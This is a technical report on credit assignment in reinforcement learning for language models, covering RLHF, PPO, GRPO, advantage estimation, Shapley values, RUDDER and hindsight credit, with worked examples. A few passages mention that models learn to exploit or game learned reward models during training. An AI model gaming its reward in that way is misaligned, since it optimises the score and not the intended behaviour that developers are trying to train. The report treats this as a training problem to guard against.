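# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models, from RLHF to reasoning and agentic training

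## Reinforcement learning for language models in three stages

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores instead of worked examples. The system produces some behaviour, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It helps models follow instructions, solve mathematical problems and carry out tasks with software tools. The score usually covers a whole piece of work. For example, a model may write thirty thousand words of reasoning before a program marks only its final numerical answer as right or wrong. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each decision contributed to the score, so that training can reinforce or discourage that decision.

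A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the rule that turns the text so far into probabilities, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Each token drawn is an action $a_t$, and the text that precedes it is the state $s_t$. A trajectory is everything the model generates and its environment returns between the prompt and the final reward. Engineers often call a sampled trajectory a rollout.

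Two more quantities, the value function and the advantage, describe how a trajectory is going before it ends. Suppose a model solves a certain algebra problem one time in four, and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value function gives the expected final reward if the current model continues from a given point, so its value at the prompt is 0.25. The model then writes down a helpful substitution, after which it would succeed six times in ten, so the value rises to 0.6. The advantage of a decision is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it, so the substitution has an advantage of +0.35. If the model then drops a minus sign and the value falls to 0.05, that mistake has an advantage of −0.55. When the final answer turns out wrong, the training algorithm receives only the text and the reward of 0, and must estimate the values and advantages.

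Advantages matter because they enter the formula by which the model changes. With $J$ for the average reward that the policy earns, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make token $a_t$ more probable after text $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative advantage reverses it. Credit assignment is the choice of what to use as $A_t$. The sum runs only over the tokens the model wrote, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over trajectories $\tau$ sampled from the current policy.

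The simplest choice, an old method called REINFORCE, assigns the whole final reward to every token. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If every reward is positive, for example, every sampled token's probability is pushed up, and only the differences between many pushes carry information. Subtracting a baseline, a reference level such as the average reward, removes much of the noise. This does not change the expected gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled token, because the probabilities at each position sum to one and the upward and downward pushes from a constant therefore cancel on average.

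### What the trajectory is, and what scores it

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods for language models, divides the history of reinforcement learning for these models into three phases. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its standard example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by hired labellers. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, and the difference between two responses' numbers gives the log odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. During reinforcement learning,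 the fine-tuned model received a prompt and wrote one response, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended.

RLHF also adds a penalty at every token to limit how far the model drifts from the original fine-tuned model. The penalty is proportional to $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the log of the ratio between the probability the model now gives that token and the probability the original gave it. Averaged over responses, this is the KL divergence between the two models, so it is called the KL penalty. RLHF needs this penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that optimises hard against it ends up with text that the reward model scores too highly. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the usual method, which applies the score to the last token and the penalty to each one. RLHF therefore supplies a number at every token, but the numbers before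 the last measure only distance from the original model, not quality.

In the second stage, reasoning training, each episode was still a single response, but responses became longer and were scored differently. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. A rule compared the final answer with the known one, or a compiler ran the submitted program against test cases, and a second rule checked that the reasoning was between the required tags. DeepSeek didn't use learned reward models for these tasks because, in its experience, models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses lengthened throughout training, although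 the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek capped responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps, then raised the cap to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped.

In agentic training, the model produces its output over multiple turns instead of all at once. In each turn, the model issues an action and the environment returns a response, which the model uses to continue. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's account of a complete training recipe, describes a typical case. Its coding agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and has a single tool, which runs a shell command and returns its output and any error messages. An episode takes tens to hundreds of these calls. When it ends, the environment runs the task's tests on the final state of the sandbox and gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise, with no reward for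 intermediate steps. The search agent, which answers questions from the open web, can receive partial credit because another language model grades its final answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reward can also come late in wall-clock time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a run in which the median rollout took about 12 minutes and about 2% took longer than an hour. In roughly one in five training steps, at least one contributing rollout had been running for more than six hours.

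Zhang's survey gives typical sizes for these settings:

| Setting | Turns | Tokens per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF: one chat response | 1 | about 500 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Harder competition problems (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 |
| AIME and similar competitions | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Simulated household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
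| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Training reports from 2026 support the table's general pattern more strongly than some of its individual rows. For RLHF, Chang and colleagues measured three public preference datasets in which the preferred responses averaged 79, 439 and 1,055 tokens, so 500 is a reasonable middle value. Their mathematics and science stage allowed 30,000 tokens per response. Their competitive-programming stage began with a limit of 64,000, which 11% to 28% of responses reached, and they later raised it to 128,000.

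The figures in the software row look high for training. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a study of software-repair agents, attempts late in training averaged about 60 turns but only 16,000 to 18,000 generated tokens. That count excludes the files and test logs that the environment returns for the model to read. Still, *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes online training on similar tasks with a limit of 100 turns and 131,072 total tokens. Amazon's search agent had a budget of 128,000 tokens, and its trajectories used 30,000 to 100,000. Both software studies trained a small model, and larger runs may well use more turns and tokens. Length also changes during a run. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a search agent's mean response grew from under 3,000 tokens to around 40,000 as it learned to read more pages before answering.

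Part of an agent's trajectory comes from outside the model, which distinguishes agentic training from reasoning training more reliably than token counts do. One answer to a programming-contest problem can contain more tokens than a whole session of software repair.

The three stages are named in the order in which they first appeared, but developers now use all three on the same model, and not always in that order. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Chang and colleagues trained for reasoning first, then for three kinds of agent, and used RLHF last, because they considered a learned preference score the easiest reward to game and so wanted to optimise against it for the least time. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a similar sequence,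 with reasoning and agentic training followed by a general stage for "human-style alignment".

Other developers train specialist models in parallel. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, which a single model then learns to imitate. Reflection combined an agentic expert and an alignment expert in a similar way. Even DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that followed the R1-Zero experiment, was trained with preference rewards in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage. DeepSeek found that using these rewards for more steps could lead the model to exploit the reward model.

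### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms supply most of the advantages that these systems train on. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains a second network alongside the policy. This is the critic, and it estimates the value function at every token. For each token the algorithm takes the critic's estimate after it, adds any reward that arrived there, and subtracts the estimate before it. That difference, usually blended with the differences at later tokens, serves as the token's advantage. PPO then adjusts the policy to increase

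$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the probability of the token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Once that ratio has moved more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction the advantage favours, the objective stops improving and the push ends. This allows several small updates on one batch of responses without the policy running far away from the data. Meanwhile the critic learns from the rewards that actually followed. In InstructGPT's case it started out as a copy of the reward model.

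Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the critic, which is typically about as large as the policy and hard to fit when only the last token has a score. Shao and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced it; Zhang's survey credits DeepSeek-R1, which adopted it afterwards. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, each receives a reward $r_i$, and the advantage of token $t$ in response $i$ is

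$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The subscript $t$ appears only on the left side of the formula, so every token in a response gets the same advantage, regardless of its contribution. This is called uniform credit. The average that the formula subtracts is the group baseline. In the original version, the objective also averages over the tokens of each response, so that a long response does not outweigh a short one just because it has more tokens, and the KL penalty moves out of the reward into a separate term. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with the same advantage formula on responses of up to 65,536 tokens, with one advantage shared by all the tokens in a response.

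If the model answers the earlier algebra problem four times and receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5 (by the sample formula, which divides by $G-1$). Each token in the correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = +1.5, and each token in the wrong responses gets (0 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5. If all four answers had been wrong, every advantage would be zero and the problem would contribute nothing to the update.

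When rewards are not simply 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation can give a partly correct answer the same advantage as a full solution. If a judge gives one response 0.1 for a partly correct answer and the other three 0, the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the advantages are again +1.5 and −0.5. Chang and colleagues met this problem with their search agent, whose judge did not always give the same answer the same grade, and they removed the division. In a comparison of two runs that differed only in that setting, the run without the division scored between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions, while the run with it scored between 49.7 and 58.7. The run without it was ahead at every matched evaluation. Versions of GRPO that only subtract the mean would give advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the original example.

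GRPO uses the group mean of 0.25 to estimate the value at the prompt and doesn't estimate the value anywhere else. If one of the three failed responses is the one with the helpful substitution and the lost minus sign, a perfectly accurate critic would assign +0.35 to the substitution and −0.55 to the lost sign, while GRPO assigns −0.5 to both.

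## What it means to give a decision credit

Marvin Minsky posed the credit-assignment problem in 1961, and researchers still have no agreed formula for credit. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they share the informal idea that credit is how much a past action contributed to an outcome, but they define it mathematically in about ten different ways. The survey also describes a trade-off in which the measures that best capture cause and effect tend to be the hardest to learn from experience.

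For training a language model, the advantage has the best claim to the name, because it is the number that multiplies each token's push in the policy gradient. With $V(s_t)$ for the value before a decision and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ for the value just after it, the credit of the decision is

$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the average of $Q$ over every action the model could take at that point, weighted by the action's probability. Credit therefore compares a decision with the model's own usual behaviour, so a mediocre step has positive credit if the model usually does worse.

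*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) interprets this difference as a causal effect. The effect of a medical treatment is the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome with some alternative. An agent with many possible actions has no single obvious alternative, so Pan and colleagues compare each action with what would normally have happened. The result is exactly the advantage. Their argument assumes that the agent can fully observe its environment.

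A decision's advantage is its causal effect on the average reward, which is different from its responsibility for a particular outcome. The advantage depends on what was likely to follow, so it stays the same whether the trajectory succeeds or fails, and a good decision can precede a reward of 0. Credit is also different from correctness, since a true statement that gets the model no closer to an answer has an advantage of zero.

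### Uniform credit is right on average

Suppose a model begins a solution with method A or method B, each with probability 0.5, and succeeds with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. It also chooses how to format the answer, which has no effect on the result. The value at the start is 0.5, so choosing A has a credit of +0.3, choosing B has −0.3, and the formatting choice has 0.

Uniform credit with a baseline of 0.5 gives every decision +0.5 when the answer is right and −0.5 when it is wrong. Neither number is the true credit of any decision in the example, but the average credit differs between decisions. A leads to success four times in five, so its average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3. The same calculation gives −0.3 for B. The formatting choice averages 0 because half of all trajectories succeed.

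There is a wrinkle in that last figure. Among the trajectories that began with A, the formatting choice averages +0.3, which looks like an error. It does no harm on average, because both formats receive the same +0.3, which cancels just as a baseline does. In general, for a baseline $b$ and final reward $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}[R-b\mid s_t,a_t]=A(s_t,a_t)+\big(V(s_t)-b\big)$$

and the term in brackets is the same for every decision the model could have made at $s_t$, so it drops out of the expected gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list six quantities that can stand in the advantage's place, including the total reward of the trajectory, and all six give the same expected gradient.

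*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves a version of this for language models, showing that one reward for the whole response gives an unbiased gradient even if the true rewards belong to individual tokens. This result is weaker than the title suggests, because an unbiased estimate can still need a great many responses before it settles near its average. In the example, one in five trajectories that begin with A fails, and training on those failures discourages A. After 100 trajectories, the average credit on the formatting choice is still typically about 0.05 away from zero, in a random direction, whereas its true advantage is zero every time. The problem with uniform credit is therefore noise rather than bias. Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance, although an algorithm has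 to estimate it first.

GRPO departs from this ideal in small ways. Its group mean includes the response's own reward, which multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/G$ (three quarters for a group of four) without changing its direction. With pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes only how much weight each prompt gets. Averaging over the tokens of each response does introduce a bias, because each token's contribution to the gradient then depends on the response's length.

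### How the reward divides among decisions

The advantages in a trajectory also have to add up. Suppose the only reward comes at the end. After the model's decision $a_t$, the environment replies, and the trajectory moves to state $s_{t+1}$. The reply may be better or worse news than expected, and the environment's surprise measures by how much:

$$B_t=V(s_{t+1})-Q(s_t,a_t)$$

Adding the advantage and the surprise at one step cancels $Q$ and leaves $V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$, the total change in value. Adding these changes over the whole trajectory cancels every intermediate value. At the end nothing remains uncertain, so the last value is the reward itself, and

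$$R-V(s_0)=\sum_t A_t+\sum_t B_t$$

When a model writes a single response, the environment only appends each token to the text, so every $B_t$ is zero and the advantages add up to the reward minus the starting value. In the failed answer to the earlier algebra problem, the advantages of +0.35 and −0.55, plus a total of −0.05 for the remaining steps, add up to −0.25, which matches a reward of 0 minus a starting value of 0.25. In the two-method example, a success that began with A earns 0.5 more reward than expected. Choosing A accounts for 0.3 of that, and the formatting for none. The remaining 0.2 comes from whatever determined the result afterwards, which could be the model's later reasoning or, for an agent, a test that passes only some of the time.

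Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derived this decomposition by treating the environment's randomness as the moves of a second, imaginary agent called nature, so the surprises are nature's advantages. They call the agent's part of the sum skill and nature's part luck. If two people buy lottery tickets and one wins, neither choice of numbers had any advantage, and the draw accounts for the whole difference. However, the agent's part can also depend on chance. A model that chooses between A and B at random gains 0.3 of "skill" whenever it happens to choose A.

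Each term in the sum also averages to zero, given everything that came before it. For the advantages this follows from the definition, because $V(s_t)$ is the average of $Q(s_t,a_t)$ over the model's own choices. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the proof for language models in one line and calls it the martingale property. The surprises average to zero for the same reason, with the environment's possible replies in place of the model's choices. Now take any two terms in the sum. Whatever value the earlier one took, the later one still averages to zero, so their product averages to zero and the two are uncorrelated. The variances of uncorrelated terms add, which gives, for a fixed prompt,

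$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}[A_t^2]+\sum_t\mathbb{E}[B_t^2]$$

The reward in the example has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The choice of method contributes 0.3² = 0.09, and the formatting choice contributes nothing. What happens afterwards contributes the remaining 0.16. After A, the reward is 0.2 above its expected value four times in five and 0.8 below it otherwise, and after B the signs are reversed. So even a decision that multiplies the chance of success by four explains only 36% of the variance in the reward. The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is at most 0.25, no matter how many decisions contribute to it.

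The advantages and surprises sum to $R-V(s_0)$ on any trajectory, whichever policy generated it, but their variances add up only if the trajectory came from the policy that defines the values. This is because the current model's advantages may not average to zero over an older model's choices.

Other ways of dividing the variance give different answers. In *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, Cloud and Laber (2020) estimate how much of a game's outcome comes from chance. They imagine fixing every chance event in advance, average the outcome over the players' choices, and measure how much that average varies across sets of chance events. Suppose chance alone decides the result after the model chooses method A or B, with a separate draw for each. Their decomposition attributes 0.09 of the variance to the model's choice and 0.08 to chance. The remaining 0.08 belongs to neither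 alone, because the choice of method determines which draw counts. The step-by-step identity assigns both 0.08 shares, 0.16 in total, to the environment. The difference can be large in practice. For most of the professionals who played the poker program DeepStack, Cloud and Laber attribute no more than about 2% of the variance in profit per hand to the cards alone.

### Redundant steps, corrected errors and idle steps

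Advantage assigns credit in a way that looks odd when either of two steps would have been enough. Suppose a response contains two independent attempts to find the key idea of a proof. Each attempt finds it with probability 0.5, and finding it once guarantees success, so the starting value is 0.75. If the first attempt finds the idea, the value rises to 1, for a credit of +0.25. If the second attempt finds it too, the value is already 1, so the second attempt gets zero credit for doing the same thing, only because it came later.

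If the model is certain to find the idea on its second attempt, the value is 1 from the start and neither attempt gets any credit, even though a response with neither attempt would have failed. Likewise, any decision the model makes with probability 1 has zero advantage, however essential it is. This is reasonable for training, because there is nothing left to reinforce, but it doesn't help explain why the model succeeded.

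When a model makes an error and later corrects it, the error and the correction each get their own credit. If a slip lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.4 and a correction raises it back to 0.6, the slip has a credit of −0.2 and the correction +0.2. These sum to zero, so the model can't gain by making mistakes in order to fix them, as it could if only corrections earned credit. The slip's credit also depends on how well the model recovers. If the model almost always notices this kind of slip, the value may fall only from 0.6 to 0.58. When the reward checks only the final answer, a second sign error that happens to cancel the first has the same positive credit as a real correction, even though it is also a mistake.

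Many correct steps have no measurable effect on a model's chance of success. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) estimated this chance before and after each step of a model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, and most steps changed it little or not at all. In one response shown in the paper, only the second step mattered, and from there on the model always reached the right answer. The later steps were presumably necessary, but they didn't raise the chance of success because the model was already going to complete them.

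### The alternative and the continuation

These cases come out as they do because of two choices hidden in the advantage: what to compare the decision with, and who carries on afterwards. Zhang makes both explicit in a general definition of a credit contrast. For an action $a$, which might be a token, a reasoning step or a tool call, the contrast amounts to

$$\Delta(a)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[R\mid z,a\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[R\mid z,a'\big]\Big]$$

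Here $a$ is the action the model took, and $a'$ is a reference action drawn from a distribution $q$. Both branches start from the same state $z$, including any part not visible in the text. The symbol $\rho$ specifies the policy that continues after the action, how long it may run, how the result is scored, and how the two branches handle randomness. Changing any of these defines a different quantity.

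If the reference is the model's own behaviour and the current model also continues after the decision, the contrast is the advantage, and A's credit is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. If the reference is always B, A's credit is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6. Both measurements are legitimate, but credit values from papers that use different references can't be compared directly.

Credit also changes as the model's own behaviour changes during training. If the model chooses A with probability $p$, the credit of A is $0.6(1-p)$. When $p$ reaches 0.9, choosing A has a credit of only +0.06, while choosing B has −0.54. A is as useful as before, but its credit has shrunk because the model now chooses A more often, which raises the average reward that A is compared against.

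The sign of a decision's credit can change with the model that continues from it. Suppose A is an elegant method that is easy to get wrong, and a weaker model succeeds 10% of the time after A and 20% after B. If it chooses each equally often, its starting value is 0.15, so A's credit is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. For a model that succeeds more often after A than after B, A's credit is positive. Credit estimated from one model's continuations may therefore be misleading when used to train another.

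Pan and colleagues identify a condition under which an action's advantage does not depend on later behaviour, which is that every available action leads to the same next step. In one of their examples, an agent moving along a chain chooses "up" for a reward of 1 or "down" for 0 at each step, and neither choice affects where it goes next. The expected total reward after "up" depends on the agent's later choices, but the advantage depends only on how often it chooses "up" at the current step. They warn that the advantage also becomes unstable in a tree-like environment, where different actions lead to completely different branches. Text is such a tree, since each choice of token produces a different text. How unstable this makes credit depends on whether those texts soon lead to similar expected future rewards, as they do after a formatting choice but may not after a choice of method.

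### Shapley values, RUDDER and hindsight credit

Three other definitions of credit have influenced work on language models, and the two-method example shows how they relate to the advantage.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, treat the pieces of a response, such as its phrases or sentences, as the team. (Zhang's survey files the method under reasoning, but Cao and colleagues built it for RLHF.) With $N$ pieces in a set $P$, and $v(S)$ for the worth of a subset $S$, the credit of piece $i$ is

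$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The credit for piece $i$ is how much the worth rises when that piece joins, averaged over every possible order of adding the pieces. The credits add up to the worth of the whole. Pieces that contribute equally get equal credit, and a piece that never changes the worth gets none.

The credits then depend on how much a response with missing pieces is worth. According to Cao and colleagues, one would ideally keep the pieces in $S$ and let the policy fill in the rest. If the two pieces are the choice of method and the choice of formatting, A raises the worth by 0.3 whether it is added first or second, so its credit is +0.3 and the formatting gets 0. The Shapley value differs from the advantage for the two redundant proof attempts. Whichever attempt is added first raises the worth from 0.75 to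 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.125, whereas the advantages are 0.25 and 0.

This is fairer, but it divides credit for a finished success, whereas the policy gradient depends on what each decision changed at the moment the model made it. Computing the exact sum also requires evaluating all $2^N$ subsets of $N$ pieces, so SCAR approximates it. SCAR replaces missing pieces with blank space before scoring the text with the reward model, so the credit partly reflects how the reward model scores text with gaps.

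RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed for games and other tasks with delayed rewards, redistributes the final reward among the steps that made it more or less likely. In the ideal version, each step receives the change in expected reward since the previous step, $Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, and the first step receives its whole $Q$. In the example, A gets 0.8, B gets 0.2 and the formatting gets 0. A final correction of +0.2 if A succeeds, or −0.8 if it fails, makes the credits sum to the actual reward.

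RUDDER gives B a positive number even though B was the worse choice, because it produces new rewards instead of advantages. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the new rewards lead to the same advantages as the original rewards. Subtracting the starting value of 0.5 from the first step's share recovers the advantages, +0.3 and −0.3. At later steps, each share equals the model's advantage plus the environment's previous surprise, $A_t+B_{t-1}$. The surprise came before the decision, so it is the same for all the alternatives and adds noise but no bias.

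Nobody knows the true $Q$, so RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final reward at every step and uses the changes in its predictions to assign credit. It learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 of 52 Atari games and slower on the other 20. The researchers warn that it has trouble with very long sequences and can introduce spurious rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a related method that gives every step an equal share of the reward, so credit is still uniform.

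Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and work backwards. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a$, and let $h(a\mid s,z)$ be the probability that it took $a$, given that the final reward turned out to be $z$. The credit is

$$\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,z)}\right)z$$

If an action looks more likely once we know the outcome, it helped to bring that outcome about. In the example, 80% of successes began with A, so A gets 1 − 0.5/0.8 = +0.375 when it succeeds. B began the other 20% and gets 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5 when it succeeds. Failures have $z=0$, so every action in them gets zero credit. The average credits for A and B are again +0.3 and −0.3. The formatting choice is equally common among successes and failures, so its credit is exactly zero in every trajectory, which is never the case with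 uniform credit.

| Measure | A, success | A, failure | B, success | B, failure | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Uniform credit, baseline 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 or −0.5 |
| Shapley value, missing pieces resampled | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| RUDDER's redistributed reward | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Hindsight credit | +0.375 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

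Hindsight credit requires every action to have some chance of leading to every possible reward, which matters for pass-or-fail tasks. If B never succeeded, all its trajectories would have $z=0$ and its credit would always be zero, although its true advantage would be −0.4. The model would still learn to avoid B, but only because training reinforced A. The method also requires learning $h$, which means predicting the action from the situation and the result.

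*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) applies the idea to language agents by looking at which actions appear in successful trajectories. With pass-or-fail rewards, an action's share of these appearances is proportional to how often the policy takes it multiplied by its $Q$. Collecting these trajectories only requires discarding the failures. In the example, 80% of the remaining trajectories begin with A, and both formats are as common as before.

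## Treating a whole response as one decision in RLHF

RLHF researchers disagree about whether to model a response as many decisions, one per token, as this report has done so far, or as a single action. In the single-action view, the model is given a prompt, picks one response out of all possible responses, and receives one reward. This is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where each pull of the arm is a complete round with its own payout. There is no credit-assignment problem in this setup because there is only one decision to credit.

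The two views lead to nearly the same formula. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and for a reward $R$ and baseline $b$

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Treating a whole response as one action is the same as giving every token in it equal credit. Lambert explains that methods that do this usually also add up the per-token KL penalties and subtract the total from the reward.

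REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is a common method that treats the whole response as one action. The model writes $K$ responses to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response gets an advantage of 1 − 0 = +1, and each wrong one gets 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Subtracting the mean of all four rewards would instead give +0.75 and −0.25. RLOO's advantages are $K/(K-1)$ times as large because each response's own reward is left out of its baseline.

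### The argument for a single action

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that token-level modelling is unnecessary in RLHF. They reason that the reward model scores only the finished response, and that each token determines the next state because the environment only appends it to the text. A researcher can therefore treat the whole response as one action without changing the task.

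The third premise is that gradient estimates are less noisy for a fine-tuned language model than for the agents critics were developed for. Those agents start out behaving almost randomly, so their gradient estimates vary widely from one trajectory to the next. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues measured a Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and found that, after the first token of a response, it put about 60% of its probability on the most likely token and more than 90% on the top 16. They conclude that the gradient is already steady enough, and that a critic adds bias for little benefit.

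They tested this with the parameter $\lambda$ in generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the rule PPO uses to blend a critic's estimates. With $\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ for the reward at a token plus the change in the critic's estimate, GAE computes

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

At $\lambda=0$, a token's credit is $\delta_t$ alone. At $\lambda=1$, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the reward still to come minus $V(s_t)$, so an inaccurate critic can add noise but no bias. In one experiment training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue, the reward fell with each reduction in $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.

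The main experiments used Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data. They used Llama-7B only on the dialogue data. GPT-4 judged the results against reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won and the average length of the Llama models' responses.

| Method | Unit of action | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Mean tokens, Llama |
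|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | token | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | token | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | response | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | response | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |

Ahmadian and colleagues report that REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points, although the smallest gap in their table is 2.8. These figures are for the vanilla policy gradient, which applies REINFORCE token by token. Since this method still treats each token as an action and learns a baseline for every position, the gap doesn't support treating a whole response as one action. It is evidence against PPO's other components, presumably $\lambda$ most of all, because clipping affected less than 5% of the loss and removing it did no harm.

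Treating the response as one action instead of many, which is the change from the second row to the third, adds 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points. RLOO does much better than the methods in both rows, but it also samples several responses per prompt, which gives it a better baseline.

I would also be careful with the Llama column, because the PPO run there may have gone badly. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, less than half the length of any other method's, and GPT-4 was judging which reply was more helpful.

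### Length and noise

The first two premises hold for a 20,000-token proof as well as for a 50-token summary, because a checker marks only the final answer and each token still determines the next state. These premises therefore can't explain why credit assignment would matter more in reasoning than in RLHF. If it does matter more, the reason must be the noise, which depends on the third premise and the length of the response. The second premise fails for agents, because tools and web pages supply part of the text.

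Ahmadian and colleagues did not measure the noise in the gradient, but it can be estimated from the concentration of probability, which they did measure. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$ at some position, the squared size of the gradient $\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ with respect to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, averages $1-\sum_i p_i^2$. This average is almost 1 for a model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, and 0 for a model that puts all its probability on one token. If the most likely token has a probability of 60% on average, the value is between 0.40 and 0.64, so the noise per token is about half what it would be with an even spread.

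The terms for different tokens are uncorrelated, for the same reason that advantages are, so their squared sizes add up over the response. Suppose the model passes half the time and the baseline is 0.5. Then $(R-b)^2$ is always 0.25, and the squared size of the uniform-credit gradient averages between 0.10 and 0.16 per token:

- For 50 tokens, the total is 5 to 8.
- For 20,000 tokens, the total is 2,000 to 3,200.

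If each token's true advantage replaced $R-b$, the total could not exceed 0.5 at either length, because the squared advantages add up on average to the variance of the reward, which is at most 0.25, and the squared size of a single term is at most 2. Using the true advantages gives the same expected gradient as using $R-b$, so nearly all of the 2,000 is noise.
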